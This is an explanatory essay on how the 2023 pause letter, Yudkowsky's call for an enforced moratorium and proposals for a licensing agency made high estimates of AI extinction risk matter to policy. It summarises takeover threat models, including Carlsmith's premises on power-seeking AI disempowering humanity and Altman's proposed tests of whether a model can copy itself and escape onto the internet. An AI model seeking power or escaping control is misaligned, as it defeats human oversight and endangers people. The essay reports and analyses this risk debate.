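# How the 2023 pause letters and treaty proposals made high-end AI risk estimates matter to policy

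## What experts disagreed about before 2023, and when a disagreement affects policy

A p(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The term began as shorthand in online discussions among people who worried about AI, and it became widely known in 2023. By then, some experts' estimates were near zero and others' were above 50%, and they had argued over the gap for years with little effect on public policy. Governments were mostly discussing measures that an expert could support at almost any estimate, such as more research, voluntary principles, and guidance on fair treatment by automated systems.

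In 2023, open letters and treaty drafts asked for much more: a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, an international agency with inspection powers, and a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train a model. These measures would require large sacrifices, which someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably reject and someone who puts it at 50% would gladly accept. According to the usual account, high-end estimates (roughly 10% or more) therefore began to matter to policy, which they mostly had not done before. This account leaves open whether the letters caused this change, and whether politicians who disagree about AI really disagree about the size of the risk.

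### The estimates in circulation by the end of 2022

The most widely repeated estimate came from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's future, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. The number made headlines, and the Australian politician Andrew Leigh was still using it in a speech three years later (Stern 2023, *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*). AI accounts for most of the total. Ord put the chance of a catastrophe from "unaligned" AI, roughly AI whose goals conflict with human ones, at about 1 in 10.

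Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so his 1 in 10 estimate for AI covers irreversible collapse or dystopia as well as extinction. He warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI. In the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA found even that range surprisingly narrow. MichaelA was also unsure whether the estimate included only systems that seize power for themselves, or also the deliberate misuse of AI and a gradual surrender of decisions to machines.

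*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) estimates the risk by breaking it into six premises about the years up to 2070. The probability given to each premise assumes that all the earlier ones are true. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, first made the report public in April 2021.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people (65%).
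2. There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
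6. This outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product of the six numbers is about 5%. Carlsmith considered this a lower bound, because a catastrophe could still happen if one of the premises were false, and in May 2022 added a note raising the total to more than 10%. Carlsmith also acknowledged that these figures were very uncertain. The same six premises gave about 1% with optimistic inputs and about 40% with pessimistic ones, and Carlsmith's own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations were freshest.

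Other people's estimates for the same argument varied far more widely. Open Philanthropy invited outside reviewers to read the report, and most of them put their own probabilities on its premises. The philosopher David Thorstad's overall estimate was 0.00002%, chiefly because he gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, put it at more than 77%.

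Ord and Carlsmith both chose to work on existential risk, and Carlsmith acknowledges that he talks mostly with people who share the concern. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covered a less select group. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences and received 738 responses, some of them partial. The survey asked them to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median respondent gave 5% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the average was 14%. About 48% of respondents gave this outcome at least a 10% chance, while 25% gave it zero.

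The survey put two further questions to separate random subsets of respondents. The median answer was 5% for the probability that AI advances cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity, and 10% for the probability that this happens because humans fail to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. AI Impacts suggests that the result may come from chance differences between the subsets or from people's familiar tendency to find a detailed story more believable than a bare one. Under either explanation, a twofold difference between two such medians means very little.

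Each of these numbers measures something slightly different. Ord's estimate covers a century, Carlsmith's stops at 2070 and covers only power-seeking AI, and the survey questions have no end date. But high-end estimates were common among specialists before anyone wrote an open letter about pausing AI. They include Ord's figure, Carlsmith's revised total, and the answers of nearly half the researchers who replied to the survey.

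### What was on the policy menu

A policy menu is the set of options that decision-makers and the public treat as open to choice at a given time. In 2022, the menu for the risk of an AI catastrophe was short, and research was the first item on it. AI Impacts asked its respondents about only one remedy, whether society should give AI safety research a higher priority. In 2022, 69% wanted it to have more or much more priority, up from 49% in 2016. The median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, which suggests that support for the remedy and estimates of the risk were only loosely connected.

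Voluntary principles were the second item. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted a set in 2019 that called for AI to be safe, transparent and accountable. In October 2022 the White House added its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. This nonbinding document sets out five protections for the public: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the option of dealing with a human instead. Its examples include biased hiring software and intrusive surveillance, and a reader whose p(doom) was zero could still endorse all of it.

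Before 2023, governments were already pursuing binding AI policies that did not depend on estimates of extinction risk. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, a law on risky uses of AI that dealt with product safety and fundamental rights. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, citing China's military modernisation.

Before 2023, stopping or slowing AI development lay outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without being dismissed immediately. The window, named after the policy analyst Joseph Overton, includes more than the policies officials are considering, because people can discuss an idea respectably for years before any official treats it as a real option. A passage by Carlsmith shows roughly where the edge of the window was. It suggests that sufficiently frightening failures might provoke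 globally coordinated responses, such as large-scale bans on certain automated systems, which "would seem out of the question in less dire circumstances". Carlsmith treated what to do as a further question.

### When a disagreement changes a choice

Suppose there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which the world loses L, and some policy would remove a fraction r of that probability at a cost C. The policy's expected benefit is p × r × L. It is worth taking if

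p × r × L > C,

and dividing both sides by rL turns this into a condition on the probability:

p > C/(rL).

The quantity on the right is the policy's decision threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which the policy is worth its cost. The threshold is low for cheap policies, and it can also be low for an expensive policy that removes enough of the risk.

An invented example shows how much depends on which options are available. In it, L is 1,000, in the same unit as the costs, and a government chooses one of three options. The last three columns of the table give each option's net benefit, p × r × L − C, for experts who put the risk at 1%, 10% and 50%.

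| Option (invented figures) | r | C | Decision threshold | Net benefit at 1% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | 1% | 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 4.95 |
| Pause | 10% | 5 | 5% | −4 | 5 | 45 |
| Treaty | 60% | 150 | 25% | −144 | −90 | 150 |

If reporting rules are the only option, all three experts support them, even if they think each other's estimates are absurd. If a pause and a treaty are also options, the expert who estimates a 1% risk still prefers the reporting rules, the expert at 10% prefers the pause, and the expert at 50% prefers the treaty.

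Because the government can choose only one option, the best choice changes at probabilities slightly above the decision thresholds. A pause breaks even at 5%, but it is better than the reporting rules only when 100p − 5 exceeds 10p − 0.05, which happens above 5.5%. The treaty is better than the pause when 600p − 150 exceeds 100p − 5, which happens above 29%. Ord's own margin of error for AI, from about 3% to 30%, includes both switching points, as does Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40%.

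In decision theory, the value of information is the amount by which learning something improves the expected result of a choice. It is zero if the answer could not alter the choice. An official who thinks each of the three experts is equally likely to be right is in effect using a p of about 20%. If reporting rules are the only option, the official gains nothing by finding out who is right, so nobody in government has reason to fund, follow or settle the dispute. If the pause is also available, finding out is worth 1.35, because the official would otherwise choose the pause and has a one-in-three chance of learning that the reporting rules are better. Adding the treaty raises the value to about 36, which is more than seven times the cost of the pause. Nearly all of that value comes from the chance of discovering that the pessimist is right.

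In the same arithmetic, changing the other estimates can change the preferred policy, just as changing p can. An expert who puts p at 10% but thinks a pause would remove only 2% of the risk, rather than 10%, goes back to the reporting rules. Another expert who puts p at 10% but thinks the treaty would cost 50, rather than 150, prefers the treaty. These two experts agree exactly about the danger but choose the weakest and strongest policies.

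Disputes over the loss, L, can be larger still. The rule depends only on the product of p and L, so an expert who puts the probability at 1% and the loss at 10,000 makes the same choice as one who puts them at 10% and 1,000. People who count all the generations that extinction would prevent may set L many orders of magnitude higher. If L is 1,000,000, the expert at 1% also picks the treaty, and the disagreement about p again doesn't affect the choice, this time because everyone favours the most drastic option. Some economic models of acceptable risk support a similar conclusion. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) finds that even a low risk justifies heavy spending on safety.

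The value of r deserves the most suspicion, because nobody has measured what fraction of the danger a pause would remove. It could even be negative, if a pause held back careful developers and let careless ones take the lead. In that case a pause would do harm at every p, and more harm at a higher p, so no threshold would exist above which it was justified. Among people who believe r is negative, someone who puts p at 50% has a stronger reason to oppose a pause than someone who puts it at 1%.

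### Why people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it

That belief was widespread among the people most worried about AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued against it in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay published on 22 December 2022, three months before the first of the open letters. The essay reports that people concerned about extinction had "historically dismissed and ignored" strategies for actively slowing AI, although they were willing to spend careers on the technical problem of making a superhuman machine safe. Grace found it odd that they met enormous technical difficulties with enthusiasm but treated political difficulties as a reason to stop thinking.

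The essay collects the reasons Grace had heard against slowing AI. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that a slowdown would mostly bind the United States and the more careful companies, so someone more reckless would win the race. Preventing this, he said, would take worldwide coordination, including with governments that are hard to talk to. He also argued that a campaign against AI progress would betray the researchers at AI companies, many of them friends of the safety community, whose goodwill mattered for getting safety measures adopted. Others told Grace that delay was futile because it would only postpone death by a few years, that nobody could persuade enough people, or that regulators understood too little to regulate well.

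Grace answers the race argument with a simple game. Two players each have ten units of wealth. Building a weapon costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Each player then does better by building, whatever the other does, which is the classic arms race. Grace next supposes that any building carries some probability, p, of destroying everything. At 50%, each player's best move is to copy the other. If Grace's payoffs are applied to other probabilities, each player should build regardless of what the other does when p is below 45%, and hold back regardless when it is above 90%. Grace says the payoffs are made up, and the real switching points could be anywhere. In this game, a high enough p not only makes restraint worthwhile, as in the decision rule, but also removes the motive to race.

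A second, more elaborate model gives a different result. Each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. Grace sets the chance of doom from unaligned AI at only 7%, makes the opponent somewhat more likely to misuse a victory, and has the opponent put everything into speed. The best policy in the model is then to put everything into safety and give up any chance of finishing first, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Most people would expect these settings to favor racing. So a modest p(doom) can support going slowly, but the answer changes with other settings and depends on assumptions about rivals that no estimate of p(doom) includes.

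Grace lists valuable technologies that societies have held back for safety or ethical reasons, in reply to the charge that such restraint is unheard of. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The list also includes nuclear power, human cloning, the genetic modification of people, and the moratorium that biologists organised in the 1970s on early recombinant DNA experiments. Several countries became similarly cautious about cloning without any explicit agreement. Grace takes this as evidence that coordination does not require a world treaty and can come from shared norms, stigma, or many governments separately seeing the same danger.

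The examples show that commercial value alone does not make a technology inevitable. They are weaker evidence against the fear of a race, because few of them, apart from weapons, involved rivals who expected the winner to dominate the loser.

On persuasion, Grace points out that the median machine learning researcher already gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity, and reports having had little trouble discussing the subject with drivers and other strangers. On futility, Grace argues that even one extra year gives time for research and for geopolitics and public opinion to change. On betrayal, Grace denies that anyone owes AI researchers silence about a danger to everybody, including the researchers. On regulators, Grace replies that ignorant rules can still slow things down, because obstructing an activity takes much less understanding than improving it. This reply is the most striking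 but perhaps the least satisfying, since clumsy rules may well slow AI without lowering the risk. Grace also concedes that several arguments for moving fast now, such as doing safety research on more advanced systems, could go either way.

Grace's essay is limited evidence that people had ruled out slowing AI, since she describes a "one-person window" into a large community and allows that things might be different in Washington. But the essay also quotes people who held the view it criticises. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, expected that trying to slow research through regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see the safety community as enemies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject, had argued that if every leading company held back, weaker ones would build the same thing a little later. His p(doom) was already among the highest.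 In the decision rule, the objection was to r, so a higher p would not have answered it.

### Was the dispute academic?

In 2022, disagreements over the size of AI risk made little practical difference to governments, but they mattered to people choosing a career or giving away money, who already had many options. These people could choose AI, pandemics, nuclear war or something else entirely, and a difference of a few percentage points could decide between them. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* ends by asking whether Ord's table should lead people to shift their careers and donations, and whether 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises on high-impact careers, should change its recommendations. MichaelA cautions that Ord's figures indicate the scale of each problem but give little information about how tractable or neglected it is. In terms of the decision rule,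 they provide p, but a donor also needs r and C.

The clearest case is a prize competition that Nick Beckstead announced in September 2022 for the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Beckstead estimated that if artificial general intelligence (AI able to stand in for human workers across the economy) arrives by 2070, there is a 15% probability that humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its future through loss of control of AI. An overall p(doom) would be lower because it also has to allow for the chance that no such AI arrives. The fund offered $500,000 for any published analysis that moved its estimate down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It wanted to know quickly if its assumptions about AI were wrong, because that would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

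The prizes put a price on the value of information. The fund offered its large prizes only for large shifts in its estimates because, Beckstead explained, these would have much clearer consequences for its work. A move from 15% to 12% would presumably have left most of its grants unchanged. No legislature in 2022 was considering a bill whose merits depended on whether the right number was 7% or 35%, so none had a comparable reason to pay for the answer.

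The competition ended early when FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Open Philanthropy later ran a contest on the same principle. It also gave a separate $75,000 award to a forecasting tournament on existential risks, held from June to October 2022, whose results it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

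## The March 2023 letter calling for a training pause

Three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter was dated 22 March and released a week later. The institute, a think tank founded in 2014, tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI organisations. More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, according to Fortune (2023), including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's page now lists 31,810 signatures.

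### What the institute asked for

The letter asked for a pause of at least six months but contains no test for when it should end. The Future of Life Institute later described the length inconsistently. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, describes a six-month pause and argues that this is too short for anyone to catch up. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper for governments published two weeks later, describes a pause that would last until companies had protocols to ensure that their systems were safe, which could take years. In the decision rule, a six-month pause has a fairly low cost, C, but probably removes only a small fraction, r, of the risk. An open-ended pause could raise both C and r.

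The pause was to cover systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the model that OpenAI had released on 14 March. In the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful. The institute answered in its FAQ that training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a good proxy, so a pause could apply to training runs above some amount of compute, which it did not specify. By the estimate in the April paper, GPT-4 had taken about 700% more compute than the next-closest model, so the limit would have affected OpenAI immediately and a few other companies soon afterwards. Smaller projects and existing products could continue.

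The institute also wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". These conditions address the old fear that only the careful companies would stop, but the letter doesn't explain how anyone would check. If companies failed to agree quickly, the letter said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". This proposal goes furthest beyond the policy options of 2022, because states would be forbidding something that companies were legally free to do. The letter gives it one sentence and doesn't specify which governments should act, under what law or for how long.

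During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. Systems that followed the protocols had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase adapted from the standard of proof in criminal trials. In a footnote, the institute cites the 2019 OECD principles as a precedent, but the passage it quotes requires only that AI systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk", a much weaker demand.

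The letter ends with a list of longer-term measures: new regulatory agencies, tracking of advanced systems and large computing clusters, watermarks for AI-generated content, audits, legal liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. *Policymaking in the Pause* turns most of this list into seven recommendations, which the institute offered to governments "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". None of the seven is a pause, and the closest is a rule that companies must complete a comprehensive risk assessment before they get access to large amounts of specialised computing power. The others include independent certification before deployment and strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems. An expert with a very low p(doom) could support nearly all of these measures.

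### A demand without a probability

The letter contains no estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. It cites Carlsmith's report but doesn't include the report's numbers. The institute did report in a footnote to the April paper that nearly half the respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. The footnote describes that outcome partly in words from a different survey question, about extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment.

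The letter puts the burden of proof on developers rather than estimating a probability. Under its rule, developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, and the confidence required rises with the size of the possible effects. Normally, someone who wants a restriction has to show that p is greater than C/(rL), but here the developer has to show that p is small, and the larger the possible loss, L, the smaller p must be. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can accept this rule, because they need only believe that nobody has yet shown the next system to be safe. That was hard to dispute in 2023, since even the developers could not explain much of what happened inside their models.

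A rule of this kind does not account for the harm caused by delay, and a strict version would have kept many useful technologies off the market. It also only postpones the argument about p. Signatories who put p at 1% and those who put it at 50% can endorse the same standard, but they will probably disagree when someone has to decide whether a developer has met it.

The institute's list of dangers was also broad, so someone who worried only about propaganda had a reason to sign. In the letter, the institute asks whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, or risk losing control of civilisation.

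### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, sending 143 emails and receiving 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 signatories, and others filled in online forms. Interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

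Almost none of the signatories interviewed had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about, though a few shared its concern about extinction. Struckman and Kupiec give no exact counts. In a short summary for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, they wrote more cautiously that "many" interviewees were not primarily concerned about existential risk.

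Most interviewees mentioned job losses. Others worried about misinformation, fraud, people's attachment to chatbots, the treatment of low-paid workers who label data, or the concentration of power in a few companies. They all thought companies were moving too fast. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as a public statement by technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but signed because the letter could have a public impact.

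People's support for strict policies did not closely match their fear of extinction. Vardi, who said that "doomsday is not upon us", was one of three respondents who raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. James Koppel, who worried most about extinction, thought that nobody should develop systems more powerful than GPT-4. But his argument didn't depend on a high-end estimate either, because he held that even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity was enough reason to stop, which amounts to setting L extremely high.

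The sample is small and lopsided, as Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge. It leans towards MIT, and about three quarters of the emails led to no contribution, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all signatories feared extinction. But it is good evidence that signing did not imply a high p(doom). This complicates the usual account of 2023, because a pause became a public option partly through the signatures of people who didn't expect a catastrophe.

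### Yudkowsky's answer in TIME

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and proposed too little. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. He gave no percentage, but he called this "the obvious thing that would happen" rather than a remote chance.

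He objected that a six-month pause was too short. More than 60 years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He also thought researchers would have to succeed on the first serious attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. On these assumptions, a six-month pause would remove almost none of the risk.

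Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track all sales of graphics processors (the chips that train AI models), and cap training compute, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, members should be willing to destroy it in an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Enforcing the halt on everyone was meant to answer his earlier objection that weaker companies would carry on.

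Such a plan makes sense only if the risk from AI is very high. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably fear the enforcement more than the AI. Yudkowsky acknowledged this connection, writing that such a large demand could succeed only if policymakers realised that their own children would otherwise die.

Some readers accused him of calling for violence or nuclear strikes. In notes added on 30 and 31 March, he denied having proposed the first use of nuclear weapons. He argued that law and treaties always rest on force, and that he had openly stated the force his plan might require so that honest opponents could reply that it was too much. He agreed that most treaties bind only their signatories, which made strikes against outsiders extraordinary, but he saw a precedent in Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

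### The question at the White House

On 30 March a reporter, identified in the official White House transcript only as "Peter", raised both documents at the daily press briefing. Peter began with the institute's letter, saying that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI and asking whether it would. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, replied that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already addressed a number of the challenges in the letter, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way.

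Peter then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether Jean-Pierre agreed that this did not sound good. The transcript records laughter, and Jean-Pierre also laughed and remarked on Peter's delivery. "It sounds crazy," Peter said. "But is it?" She referred again to the process and the blueprint. Peter asked whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, though Yudkowsky had written that none of the danger depended on AI being conscious. Jean-Pierre said that the administration was taking the matter very seriously. After more laughter, she thanked Peter for the drama, and another journalist turned to "a little more serious topic", Russia's recent detention of an American reporter.

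The laughter is weak evidence of what officials thought, because Peter's phrasing invited it. Jean-Pierre's answers are better evidence, because she gave essentially the same reply to a request for regulation and to a prediction that everyone would die. The prediction had reached the White House within a day of its publication, but it had not changed what the government offered.

### Rivals, enforcement and unused computing power

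Critics asked who would gain from a pause. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post from 30 March, points out that the threshold closely described OpenAI's newest model. Other companies, many of which employed signatories, could improve their own systems while OpenAI waited.

In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute responded to the worry that other countries would catch up during a pause. It argued that six months was too short for that and that nobody wins by building a system they may be unable to control. The second argument works only for people who already believe in the danger, because someone who puts the risk near zero would think that whoever finishes first wins. The first argument creates a problem for the institute's own case, because if six months is too short for rivals to catch up, it may also be too short to make AI safe. The institute conceded that coordinating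 its wider measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

Other critics and some signatories doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan told Struckman and Kupiec that companies were unlikely to stop, partly because they did not trust each other to do the same. The Future of Life Institute's answer, in *Policymaking in the Pause*, was to monitor the hardware used for training. Training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips running for months, and only a few firms supplied the key components, so governments could monitor large runs far more easily than they could monitor data or talent. The institute proposed that governments monitor how data centres use computing power, that cloud providers check who their customers are, and that software built into the chips alert regulators to unauthorised training runs.

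This could plausibly enforce a later agreement, but hardly any of it existed in March 2023. The institute noted that American limits on chip exports did not cover large clusters inside the United States, and that companies in the restricted countries had got around the limits by renting computing power from cloud providers. An immediate pause would have had to rely largely on what companies said about themselves.

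A further objection is that the first training runs after a pause could be much larger than the last ones before it, because chip makers would keep producing better chips and researchers would keep improving algorithms. This build-up is known as a compute overhang. If, for illustration, the largest affordable run doubles every six months, a developer that skips one doubling would return with a run four times the size of its last. After a ten-year halt, the jump would be about a millionfold. Researchers would have missed the systems in between, in which they might have found faults while the stakes were lower.

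The institute does not address this objection in its FAQ, though the effect would be fairly small for a six-month pause. The objection is stronger against a long halt like the one Yudkowsky proposed, if that halt ever broke down. However, it assumes that companies would keep buying chips they were not allowed to use for training. A long halt would probably reduce demand for chips. The institute and Yudkowsky also both wanted controls on large clusters, which would let governments decide how quickly training resumed. A pause is therefore most likely to make later progress more abrupt if it covers only training.

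### Whether fear of extinction distracts from present harms

The sharpest criticism came from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", is the letter's first reference. In a statement on 31 March, which Fox Business covered in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds". Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

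The institute replied that present harms such as discrimination and misinformation were also deeply concerning, that it had supported the European Union's AI Act and other measures against them, and that the two kinds of problem were not mutually exclusive. The criticism continued, and later in 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on existential risk, examines that position at length.

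*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates several claims within the argument that talk of extinction is a distraction. One is that such talk increases hype and investment. This would be a distraction only if the increase is real, the talk caused it, and it draws effort away from present harms. The paper casts doubt on whether the talk caused the increase, offering the simpler explanation that ChatGPT brought in the interest and money, and rapid development then made more people worry about extinction.

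Another claim is that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about AI's other effects. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim with preregistered hypotheses in three online experiments. The 10,800 participants included 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants saw five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

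Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on a 1-to-5 scale. If the distraction claim were right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, here corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

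| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

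Only one of the seven changes was negative, a drop in the perceived impact of immediate harms. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. The only clear effect was an increase. In every group of the third study, participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

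These results are strong evidence against the idea that stories about extinction crowd out other worries for readers. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant can rate every danger as serious without having to choose between them, whereas a legislature has limited time and a research funder has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes a similar point and discusses the experiments alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. At the briefing on 30 March, at least, present harms displaced extinction, when Jean-Pierre answered a question about extinction with a document mostly about present harms.

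### The six months that followed

No company announced a pause. On 30 May, as company leaders were signing a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, the Future of Life Institute (2023) complained that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown" and that competition had if anything intensified. Earlier that month, Google had said it was already training Gemini, its next major model. In July Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, launched his own AI company, xAI.

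It is harder to say whether anyone crossed the institute's line during those months, because the line applied to training, which outsiders couldn't observe, and not to releases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, though he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia, another signatory whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. He believed they had slowed down, but admitted it was impossible to know.

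By September the institute had seen no sign of a pause. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), executive director Anthony Aguirre said that companies acknowledged the potential need for a pause but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" one might happen. The institute pointed to more activity among governments, including hearings in the US Congress and a stricter draft of the European AI law. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, noted that no new laws had passed and that no major company had committed to disclosing its training data. When the six months ended on 22 September, no government had imposed the moratorium that the institute had asked for if companies failed to act.

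## The extinction statement and the call for a nuclear-style agency, May and June 2023

The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the March letter, but two months later all three signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In the weeks between, one of the field's pioneers left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, and OpenAI proposed first a national licensing agency and then an international inspection agency.

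Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May. He had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work because he could not see how to stop bad actors from misusing it. SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023) reported that he also argued researchers should slow AI development until they understood the risks better. The March letter had asked for something similar, though Hinton had not signed it.

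### Altman asks the Senate for licences

Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May, alongside Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. According to the transcript in Hendrix's *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023), Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to say what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits by experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release, including tests of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet.

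Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to decide who needed a licence would be to set a threshold for training compute, which regulators would have to adjust as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capability, and suggested covering models that can manipulate people's beliefs or help to create new biological agents. His licensing scheme would exempt smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects. It would also exempt the models of 2023, because he intended it for systems approaching artificial general intelligence.

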